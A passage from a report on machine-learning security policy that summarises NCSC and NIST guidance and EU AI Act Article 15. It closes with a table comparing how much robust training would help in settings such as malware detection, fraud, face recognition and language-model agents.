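The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) describes defences built into the model as often "imperfect, or untested outside of the research domain". It therefore concentrates on practical measures, advising developers to assess what happens to the wider system if the model fails, limit access to the model, log users' queries and add controls outside the model, such as fixed rules or human review. The centre asks developers to apply the principles in proportion to the risk, not as a checklist.

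The 2025 taxonomy from NIST covers techniques in more detail. It presents adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion, and discusses how they can reduce accuracy and require more computing. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the choice to the developer.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't specify a technique, so a provider could use adversarial training, controls around the model or both. Because the article also requires accuracy, providers must consider how robust training affects the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

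These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The Act's list of high-risk uses mostly leaves out the security uses where the evidence for adversarial training is strongest. It doesn't include malware detectors or spam filters, and it expressly exempts AI that detects financial fraud. The companies with the best reasons to use adversarial training will therefore mostly have to decide for themselves whether to use it.

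### How the settings compare

In the table, "evidence" means that experiments on robust training in that setting support the rating. "Expectation" means that the rating follows from the five questions and results in other settings.

| Setting | Motive to attack | Control of inputs and retries | Can developers state the changes? | Harm from an error | Cheaper control | Likely gain from robust training | Basis |
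| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware detection | Strong | High | Partly | High | Partial | High, with regular retraining | Evidence |
| Payment fraud | Strong | Medium | Mostly | Medium | Partial | High for tree models | Evidence from one fraud dataset |
| Spam | Strong | High | Partly | Low | Good | Moderate | Evidence for inserted text, expectation for rewritten messages |
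| Network intrusion | Strong | Low | Partly | High | Partial | Low to moderate | Expectation |
| Face recognition | Strong | Medium | Rarely | High | Good | Low with a camera, moderate with uploads | Expectation, plus one documented fraud |
| Content moderation | Strong | High | Partly | Medium | Partial | Moderate with a shared encoder | Expectation |
| Road vehicles | Weak | Low | Partly | Very high | Good | Low | Expectation, plus evidence on fog |
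| Medical imaging | Weak | Low | Partly | Very high | Good | Low | Expectation |
| Robot control | Usually none | Low | Mostly | High | Partial | Moderate to high | Expectation |
| Language-model agents | Strong | High | No | High | Partial | Moderate, for model developers | Evidence |
| Internal analytics | Weak | Low | Mostly | Low | Good | Very low | Expectation |
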